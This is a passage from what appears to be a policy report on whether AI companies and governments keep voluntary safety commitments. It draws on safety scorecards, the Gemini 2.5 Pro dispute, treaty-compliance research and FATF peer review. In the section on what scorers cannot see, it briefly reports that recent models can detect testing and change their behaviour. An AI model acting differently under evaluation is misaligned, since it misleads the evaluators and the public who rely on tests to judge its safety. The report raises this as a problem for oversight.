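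By mid-2026 the main concern had shifted from companies lacking frameworks to companies weakening them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

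Revising a framework does not in itself break the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, according to the text archived in AGORA. Some companies revise often. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 a few months later. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the changes that version 3.0 made to its pause commitments.

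The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably risky model has no exception for competition. Suppose a company rewrites its framework to let it continue with a model above its risk threshold if a rival has already released something similar, and then does so. It has followed its own framework but broken its Seoul promise. A scorer who compares the company's conduct only with the current framework would miss the breach. To notice it, a monitoring body would have to keep every old version of the framework and compare each new one with the original promise.

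### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the institute's index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F zero.

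| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed at Seoul? | Safety framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Published, substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | None |
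| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | None |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | None |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | None |

Signing at Seoul does not guarantee a good grade. Mistral signed and came last, behind two Chinese companies that never did.

These grades are often a poor guide to whether a company keeps its promises. Most of the indicators measure good practice in general, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low grade. For example, one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey.

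The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They found that frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. It is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. At xAI, no procedure links crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model, which makes the threshold nearly meaningless.

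The survey also gives a baseline for newer promises. OpenAI told the institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. By November the company had signed the Paris Declaration, in which developers promised to share information on such incidents. If OpenAI gives the same answer in a later survey, that will be fairly good evidence that signing changed little.

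### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March without publishing a safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card, a document that describes a model and its testing, at the full launch. Days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, TIME reported.

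Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google appeared to have broken its White House commitments too. The company had promised a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and it described Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a release.

Google published the model card 22 days after the model, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a longer report appeared in late June.

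In their letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published on 29 August, the parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, called Google's conduct a "failure to honour" its promise. They objected to the delay, the thin model card and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work.

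Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave UK AISI access only after releasing the model on 25 March.

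The letter's case is weakest on timing. The Seoul text sets no date for publishing a model's test results and does not define deployment, which is presumably why the letter's signatories asked Google to adopt rules on both. Their case is stronger on outside testing. Google had promised to explain what role outsiders play, but it named the outside testers only after five months and repeated questions from the press. Its reply was also less reassuring than it sounded, because a test that begins after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it.

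Other companies had also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Nolan reported. That argument is partly convincing, since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, but it lets the company decide which of its models the promise covers. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

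### What scorers cannot see

Outside scorers find it hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this, and adds that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. For example, its table records that Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework, based on Anthropic's own account. The institute also cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Protecting weights was the commitment on which companies did worst in the White House study, but it is unclear whether they are failing to do it or just not describing how they do it.

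More disclosure would help only partly. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A company could therefore run every test it promised, publish all the results honestly, and still mislead people about how the model behaves in ordinary use. To check for this, evaluators would need access inside the company and methods good enough to detect when a model behaves differently under test.

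### The governments' record

All of these scorecards grade companies rather than the governments that signed at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, although researchers regularly score the promises leaders make at G7 and G20 summits.

The most concrete government promises are fairly easy to check. The Bletchley signatories met again in 2024 as agreed, some of them set up the network of testing institutes, and the OECD built its questionnaire at the G7's request. Governments, like companies, seem to be best at keeping promises that require only holding a meeting or publishing something.

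The governments' promise at Bletchley to build national policies suited to the risks is harder to judge. Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary in 2024, said during that year's election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, TIME reported, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to align itself more closely with the Trump administration. Kyle made his pledge in a campaign rather than at a summit, but it was the sort of policy the Bletchley signatories had in mind. The declaration set no deadline for countries to act, so anyone scoring Britain would have to decide whether the delay broke the Bletchley promise or only postponed keeping it.

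## Does checking voluntary promises change what signatories do?

Nobody has directly tested whether monitoring makes AI companies or governments keep their promises. The available evidence comes from treaties, laboratory games, opinion surveys and a well-documented case involving oil tankers. It suggests that checking helps when promises are fairly easy to keep, particularly if a signatory loses something when others find out it broke one. There is little evidence that checking alone makes signatories keep difficult promises.

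### Why signatories break promises

Scholars disagree about why states break international agreements. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom do so on purpose. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so two governments can read the same clause differently in good faith. Some governments lack the money or expertise to do what they promised. Others need years to make the required changes and look like violators in the meantime. If this is right, a monitoring body should clarify the rules, collect regular reports and arrange help for governments that struggle to comply. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

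The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles was ambiguous about where certain large radars could be built. It allowed them only "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. It was debatable whether the treaty permitted this, and the United States did not react. The next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought American silence had encouraged it. Google relied on a similar ambiguity in the Seoul text when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release.

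Capacity matters most when a government promises to change what other people do. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, it has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes laws, technical judgment and money. Governments' promises about AI often depend on changing what others do too. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration, may well need help to run a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Capacity matters less when a company promises something it can do without help, such as Google publishing a test report on time.

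This theory rests on the assumption that states tend to comply. They negotiate treaties that suit them, their officials follow existing rules because reconsidering every decision takes time, and states feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove the assumption statistically. For example, it is unclear how much Iraq's respect for Turkey's border should count as compliance when it invaded Iran and Kuwait. The point about legal obligation does not apply to voluntary promises. The point about routine may apply to companies, because staff will probably follow a safety framework once it is part of the release procedure, at least until executives rewrite it.

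Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance may be high only because the promises were easy. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She hears few mistakes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and few in a district that made no cuts, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have chosen easier music. States also choose which promises to make, so a low rate of breaches is weak evidence of how they would treat a hard one.

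Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if each country expects the other to abandon the deal for two periods after a breach. Even the threat of abandoning it for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much countries value the future, but deeper promises generally need heavier penalties.

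The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues cite mostly fits their argument. The second American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms let the two countries' stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the treaty that required them. When trade agreements became more demanding, governments also strengthened enforcement, and the World Trade Organization now authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they made deep cuts without penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were less demanding than they looked, because the Soviet system was collapsing anyway. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

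The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, an agreement on air pollution, is hard to explain with Chayes and Chayes's theory. Its language was clear, the parties had enough time, and statistical analysis found no sign that states with more political capacity complied better. The theory fits AI commitments much better because they are full of undefined terms, although a company may have wanted those terms left undefined.

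### When a promise is worth keeping

Most of this dispute fits into one inequality. A signatory that acts on its own interests will keep a promise when

c < (p × s) + h

Here c is what the signatory gives up to keep the promise, p is the chance that others will discover a breach, s is what the signatory loses if they do, and h is any help or benefit it gets for keeping its word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 30 if a breach were discovered and gets no help or benefit for keeping its word, so s = 30 and h = 0.

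| Chance of exposure (p) | Expected loss from a breach (p × s) | Promise costing 10 | Promise costing 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | Broken | Broken |
| 0.5 | 15 | Kept | Broken |
| 1 | 30 | Kept | Broken |

Better monitoring raises p, the chance that a broken promise is exposed. If the company would lose 30 from exposure, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 would give it enough reason to keep the promise that costs 10, but even certain exposure would not be enough for the one that costs 40. With p at 0.5, the company would keep that promise only if it stood to lose more than 80 from exposure, or if it received help worth more than 25 for keeping it.

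Chayes and Chayes in effect believe that signatories usually give up little by complying, or never weigh what they would give up against the risk of a penalty. Clearer wording makes a breach more likely to be recognized, because observers can agree on what counts as one, and technical help makes compliance easier. Downs and colleagues believe that the most valuable promises demand a lot from signatories, so the penalty for a breach has to grow with the demand. A company that had already planned to publish its test results gives up almost nothing by promising to do so and needs no monitoring.

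The inequality leaves out that a company's c depends on what its rivals do. Delaying a model for a month of extra testing could hurt a company much more if competitors release theirs in the meantime than if they delay too. A company that trusts a monitor to catch rivals breaking their promises may therefore find its own easier to keep. But if the monitor found that a rival had broken its promise, the company would have a good excuse to do the same.

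### The oil tankers

The most relevant historical case concerns oil tanker owners, who were private firms in a competitive industry. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but until 1978 discharges ran at between three and thirty times the legal limit. The UN's shipping agency then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

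Downs and colleagues take this case from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whose work supporters of the management theory had cited as evidence for their own view. The case gives both sides some support. The new rule greatly raised the chance of exposure, because an inspector can see a tank in port, while a discharge in mid-ocean may have no witnesses. It also raised the penalty for exposure, because port authorities could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The two changes came together, so it is impossible to say how much either would have achieved alone.

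A body for AI commitments could copy the first change fairly easily. A promise to publish the results of specific tests on the day of release is much easier to check than a promise to test responsibly. The second change is harder to copy because the tanker rules relied on governments' legal power over their own ports, and a voluntary scheme has no comparable power.

### What criticism adds

The main penalty for breaking a promise with no legal force is other people's disapproval. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested the effect of disapproval in a game played by 195 students in Germany in groups of five. Each player received five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above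 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips, the group's total. The group did best if everyone contributed all their chips, but each player had a financial incentive to keep all of their own.

Players first chose a group target, then pledged individual amounts, then contributed in two stages. In some groups, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6. Everyone saw the average grades, but grades had no effect on anyone's money. Some of these groups graded after the pledges, some between the two contribution stages, and some at the end.

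Grading raised the targets players proposed by about 13 chips, from 79. When it came at the midpoint, the rise was smaller and could have been chance. Contributions changed much less. Groups that graded at the end contributed the most, 19% more than ungraded groups, which lowered their average risk of the €20 loss to 62%, compared with 84% for ungraded groups. But if grading had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect on contributions. If grading increased them, it did so by raising targets, which raised pledges and made players expect more of one another.

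Players in every group, including those without grading, could see exactly what each player had contributed. In terms of the inequality, p was already 1, and the experiment added a very small s. It therefore measures the effect of mild criticism when contributions are already visible. It doesn't measure the effect of disclosing information that was previously hidden, which is mainly what AI monitoring would offer.

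The experiment probably applies more to frontier AI companies than to the UN, because it involved a few players who could watch one another closely. The eleven most successful groups had almost no members who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six least successful averaged 1.66 such members, and other players cut their own contributions in response. A frontier developer that openly ignored its promises might have a similar effect on its rivals. The students' grades also suggest caution about self-reports. In the groups that graded at the end, players gave themselves an average of 2.4, while the others gave them 3.6. However, a company's safety work is hard to count, unlike the chips in the experiment.

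Later laboratory work has been more encouraging. When players bargained over their pledges, pledge and review improved results in every setting, perhaps because players willing to cooperate if others did could test their partners without risk.

Criticism may work better when the audience has some power over the signatory. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked American adults in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Their main experiment, with 2,884 participants, randomly varied whether the government then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5% or cut them by the full 25%. Some participants, also chosen at random, read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

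| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government gained only nine percentage points by doing everything it had promised instead of a fifth of it. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, the gain was about thirty points. Criticism hardly changed opinions of a government that had done nothing, presumably because people already disapproved. Whether the critics were allies made no significant difference.

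These figures also allow a rough comparison between exposing a shortfall and condemning it. If voters wrongly believed that the government had made the full cut, 73% would approve. Approval would fall to 64% if they learned the truth, and to 42% if they also heard foreign criticism. A monitoring body that published its evidence without a finding might therefore lose much of the possible effect on approval, although Tingley and Tomz tested criticism by countries, not by a secretariat.

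Governments can limit the loss of approval by apologising and promising to do more. When the imaginary government did this, approval for the 5% cut fell by eight points instead of 22. Telling other countries not to meddle helped much less. An apology is easy to make, so a monitor would need to go back and check whether the government kept its second promise any better than its first.

This experiment measured opinions of an imaginary government, and participants were certain to see the criticism, which real voters often miss. The result is more useful for governments' promises on AI than for companies' promises, since companies face no elections. Companies can instead lose customers, staff, investors or the goodwill of regulators. Tingley and Tomz point to research on companies' environmental records, which found that firms win goodwill for partial efforts and that criticism from campaign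 groups can take some of it away. If the pattern holds for AI, criticism should hurt most where a company has published a safety framework but left out something it promised, such as the conditions for halting development. Criticism might also hurt a company with no framework, because few people know which companies lack one, whereas participants in the experiment knew what the government had failed to do.

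Shaming does not always work. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, another survey experiment, tested support for joining an imaginary treaty against explosive weapons and found that foreign praise increased support while shaming did not. Joining an agreement is different from keeping one, but the finding gives a monitor a reason to name the signatories that have done well. Some scholars also fear that foreign criticism will make people rally behind their own leaders. According to an article in New Security Beat, this reaction is unlikely to drive countries out of climate agreements, but more research is needed on when criticism provokes defiance. The risk could be greater for AI if the critics and the company they criticized came from rival countries.

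### Reports that someone reads

The best evidence that reporting changes conduct comes from human rights treaties. States that have joined the UN Convention against Torture must report regularly on how they have carried it out. A committee of independent experts reads each report, questions the government's representatives and publishes recommendations. Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, collected data on these reports and found that the process was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment. Creamer and Simmons (2018), in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women’s Rights*, found positive effects in the UN reporting system for women's rights, contrary to a common view that such reports are essentially useless.

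Their explanation is that reporting gives people at home material they can use to press their government. Charities write their own reports to contradict the government's, newspapers cover the hearing, and members of parliament take up the recommendations. The committee cannot punish anyone, but it can make it politically harder for a government to carry on as before.

The research on self-reporting under the torture treaty is encouraging for a voluntary AI body, with two reservations. First, torture is already illegal under the treaty, so campaigners can accuse a government of breaking the law, which is a stronger charge than breaking a promise. Second, "self-reporting" in this research includes questioning by an expert committee. The OECD's framework for the Hiroshima code publishes participants' answers without that questioning, so the success of the Geneva committees is not evidence that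 the OECD's framework works.

Domestic politics of this kind would affect companies less directly than governments, but it could still influence them, because journalists, employees, shareholders and legislators can all use a public finding to press a company. Journalists' questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, eventually led Google to name some of its outside testers, though this doesn't show whether Google tested its next model any differently.

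### Would they have done it anyway?

Comparing signatories with non-signatories has a serious weakness, because they chose whether to sign. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Sick people would take it and healthy people would not, so comparing the two groups afterwards would reveal very little about the drug. With promises, the bias is usually the opposite, since those who already intend to behave well are the most willing to sign.

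Von Stein examined a promise in the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty. Members that accept Article VIII of the treaty agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in about 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, so the promise looks very effective. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons accounted for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to restrict payments.

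However, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. During those years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF generally pressed members to remove restrictions before encouraging them to sign, so signing partly certified a change they had already made.

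Some of the relevant differences, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets, do not appear in the data. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. Each equation includes a term for unmeasured influences. If the unmeasured influences that make a country sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, an ordinary comparison overstates the treaty's effect. For signatories, the estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and those on restricting payments was a substantial −0.53. After correcting for it, von Stein found that the promise itself had little effect.

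Countries might instead have removed their restrictions because they were planning to sign and wanted a good reputation afterwards, in which case the treaty was partly responsible for the change. Von Stein considers this unlikely, partly because restrictions became more common again in the years after signing and future signatories had behaved differently from other countries long before they signed.

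Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusion. They argued that a treaty can attract countries that are inclined to comply and also hold them to it when they are later tempted to stop. They also objected to the strong statistical assumptions behind von Stein's method. Their theoretical point seems right, though it shows only that a promise could have this effect. It matters for AI because a company may sign sincerely and then face much stronger competition two years later.

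Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't have caused them to start. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. It is unlikely that all three had already planned to publish then, so the deadline probably led some companies to publish earlier and may have led some to write frameworks they otherwise wouldn't have. It is much less clear whether the deadline made any company's models safer.

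Companies that answer the OECD's questionnaire are probably more careful on average than those that ignore it, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of reporting. A secretariat without the staff to review every signatory in its first year could choose the order at random, then compare the companies it had reviewed with those still waiting. Twenty companies are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would be better evidence than anyone has now.

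### Does monitoring make signatories promise less?

A signatory that expects strict checking has a reason to promise less. Chayes and Chayes observe that governments may settle for looser, more general terms when they doubt that the parties will comply. They find this acceptable because a vague agreement can be the start of more serious attention to a problem. Downs and colleagues are more critical, and see it as making compliance easier by promising less.

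Losing an ambitious promise matters less if the signatory was never going to keep it. Suppose the invented company from earlier, which loses 30 if it is caught breaking a promise, gains 12 in good publicity from each promise it signs. When the chance of exposure is 0.1, it loses only 3 on average by breaking a promise, so it signs both the promise that costs 10 to keep and the one that costs 40, and breaks both. When the chance is 0.5, the average loss rises to 15. The company now signs the cheaper promise and keeps it, because 10 is less than both 12 and 15. It refuses the expensive one, because keeping it or breaking it would lose the company more than the 12 it would gain. Counting only signed promises would make monitoring look harmful, even though the company now keeps one promise instead of none.

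Strict checking might lead companies to promise only what they are certain to deliver. That would be a loss when a company honestly wanted to attempt something difficult but was unsure it could succeed. A monitor could reduce this risk by treating a company that misses a target and explains why differently from one that hides its failure.

Barrett and Dannenberg found that review made players in their experiment promise more, and they found no evidence that it harmed cooperation. However, in the groups that graded at the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount. The students played for money only once, but companies and governments return for the next summit, and those that were criticized for falling short of an ambitious pledge might promise less there.

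The four AI companies that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause did so while no official body was checking whether they kept them. Competition seems a more likely cause than fear of being caught breaking them. If so, evidence that rivals were keeping their own promises might have made the pledges easier to keep.

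## How do governments review one another through a standing secretariat?

In at least three fields outside AI, governments have agreed to let outsiders examine whether they keep their promises, and a permanent secretariat carries out much of the review. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews countries' controls on money laundering, although its recommendations are not binding. The Paris climate agreement lets each state choose its own target but obliges it to report on progress. The OECD Working Group on Bribery monitors compliance with a binding treaty but has few ways to enforce it other than public criticism.

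### A mutual evaluation, step by step

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. FATF has about forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions follow its forty recommendations, most of them through regional bodies. The recommendations ask governments to outlaw money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and to make banks check who their customers are.

FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations because members supply the people who assess other members. Its procedures set out each step (FATF, 2024), and it amended them again in June 2026. FATF's plenary (the full meeting of its members) adopted the report on Canada that month.

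The secretariat and the country agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary. Governments then volunteer assessors, and FATF's president confirms a team, usually of five or six people, including legal, financial and law enforcement experts. The assessors must pass a training course and declare any conflict of interest.

The country being assessed bears the burden of proving that it complies. Under the standard timetable, Canada was due to send the team a detailed account of its laws in about March 2025. Other governments could comment on how well Canadian officials cooperate with them. The secretariat turns the team's legal analysis into a draft, and the country comments on two versions of it before the assessors travel.

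The visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, banks and others. The assessors can ask to meet private firms without a government official present. Before they leave, they give the government a written summary of their preliminary findings. Canada's visit had to end by late November 2025, because the rules require at least 29 weeks between the visit and the plenary.

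The team gives two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, it rates the country's laws and institutions against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, it rates the results against eleven outcomes, from high to low. A country that outlaws terrorist financing but ignores obvious cases could score well on technical compliance but poorly on effectiveness. People who score AI companies have mostly been able to assess only the equivalent of technical compliance.

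The government under review gets four weeks to comment on the first full draft. Three reviewers from other countries or assessment bodies then check the second draft for quality and consistency with earlier reports, though they cannot change it. The assessors and the government then meet face to face, and the draft goes to all members six weeks before the plenary. Officials narrow the disagreements to about five issues, and the plenary discussion of the report typically lasts three or four hours.

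The plenary changes the draft only by consensus, so a government that dislikes a rating has to persuade the other members. If a country misses its deadlines, the president may write to the minister responsible, and the assessors can still finish the report with whatever information they have. FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of adoption, unless members raise serious concerns about its quality.

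### From a bad report to the grey list

Each report lists the most important actions the country must take, normally no more than two or three for each outcome. How closely FATF follows up on these actions depends on the country's ratings.

| Type of follow-up | Ratings that lead to it (any one is enough) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | None of those below | The country reports on itself after three years |
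| Enhanced | Five "partially compliant" ratings; one "non-compliant"; a failing rating on any of six core recommendations; moderate effectiveness on six outcomes; low effectiveness on one | Experts from other members analyse its progress after three years |
| Review that can lead to listing | Fifteen failing ratings for technical compliance; failing ratings on three core recommendations; low or moderate effectiveness on nine outcomes, with at least two low; low effectiveness on six | The country generally gets one year to improve before a regional group of experts reviews it |

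The numbers are minimums, and a rating of partially compliant or non-compliant counts as failing. Fixed thresholds make it harder for members to spare a friendly government at this stage.

If the country hasn't done enough after its year, the experts draw up a new plan with deadlines, and FATF asks the country for a political commitment to it. Once the plenary adopts the plan, FATF names the country as under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. If a country refuses to commit or makes too little progress, FATF may issue a harsher statement and ask banks to apply extra checks, and may eventually call for countermeasures. The harsher black list contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

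Monaco's case shows how a country gets off the FATF grey list. FATF added Monaco in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*). Two years later, it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but the country still had to pass an on-site inspection (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). These inspections normally last two days, and a team of at least five people checks that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, 28 months after listing it. On the same day, it warned Vietnam about its slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

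### What listing did to laws

The best-known evidence comes from a UCLA Burkle Center talk by Julia Morse, a political scientist at UC Santa Barbara. About twenty countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than a hundred had them six years later. Morse attributes much of the change to the public list that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in February 2010.

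Almost every country that FATF listed adopted a strong law within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had such a law, while about 20% of the never-listed countries did. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

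Morse argues that banks punish listed countries without anyone ordering them to. Regulators require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine banks that don't. Fines for weak controls came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. But regulators leave banks to work out which customers are risky, and FATF's list gives them a simple, credible measure to use. Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher charges, and some foreign banks pull out altogether. Local banks respond by asking their own government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do.

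The Philippines' first listing had little visible effect on lending from foreign banks. Lending dropped sharply later, after the country had stayed on the list and FATF had threatened to move it to a higher level. Firms that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad became important advocates of reform. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found the same pattern more widely: international banks moved resources away from listed states.

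The evidence on banks is weaker than the evidence on laws. In the conference draft *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Ruchala and Nance (2021) repeated the analysis of cross-border bank lending with fuller data, and the effect of listing disappeared. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that listing was associated with worse economic results in several respects, particularly between 2008 and 2015, but also with some better results in later years. One possible reason for the better results is that from February 2016 FATF added only countries that had committed to a plan, so investors could also take a listing as a sign that reform was coming.

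Listing also brings a deadline, a detailed plan, regular questioning by foreign experts and sometimes a threat of harsher measures. Türkiye, a member, acted only after FATF threatened to suspend it. The gap between nearly 100% and 25% reflects the combined effect of all this, plus any differences between the two groups of countries. It is strong evidence that the process got laws passed, but it can't show that banks were the reason. Governments may have feared a loss of business that never came, or cared more about what other governments thought of them.

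It is also uncertain whether the laws reduced crime. Morse reports that countries that adopted comprehensive laws had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks afterwards, but cautions that governments worried about terrorism were probably taking other measures against it too. There is almost no good data on how much money is laundered.

### Box-ticking, poor countries and uneven treatment

Passing a law is the easiest part of complying, and many governments have done little more. By 2025 nearly every country had a law against terrorist financing. That year FATF found that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. FATF rates effectiveness separately to show where governments have passed laws that have little effect, although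 assessors don't always agree on what an effective system looks like.

Some of the people harmed had nothing to do with crime. Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now often have one, which can charge what it likes. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse notes that other banking rules also contributed to this. Charities have had trouble moving money to places where terrorists operate, and some governments have used FATF's recommendation on non-profits as an excuse to restrict groups they disliked.

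FATF replies that it never asked banks to abandon whole countries, and that they should judge the risk of each customer. That is true, but banks decide for themselves which customers are worth keeping, and FATF cannot order them to return to countries they have left. It has done more to change its own rules. In 2023 it revised its recommendation on non-profits to require proportionate measures, and FATF (2026) reported in June that it had changed its sanctions standard to protect humanitarian aid. MONEYVAL, the European regional body, has added an optional procedure for addressing unintended consequences.

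Evaluations can also affect trade in countries that FATF never lists. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses the staggered dates of evaluations to estimate the effect of stricter rules. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4% on average, though by much less where their rules became more alike, and foreign direct investment rose by 8%.

Critics complain that FATF treats countries unevenly because a small group of members writes the rules for everyone. Fiji might reasonably ask why it needs the same laws as a major financial centre. Meanwhile, leaked financial documents such as the Panama Papers have shown that people can hide money in the United States through trusts and property. None of the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026) was a FATF member. FATF has listed members before, including Greece,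 Türkiye and South Africa, but a public statement needs consensus in the plenary, which gives some protection to a country with close allies there.

The current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, tries to correct several of these faults. According to FATF (2022), the cycle now lasts six years, and countries have three years to fix the problems assessors found, after which they automatically face further measures. Countries with bad ratings go straight into the review that can lead to listing if they are FATF members, are rich, or have more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). The least developed countries generally get two years to improve instead of one, and FATF can leave them out of the active review if members agree that they pose no significant risk.

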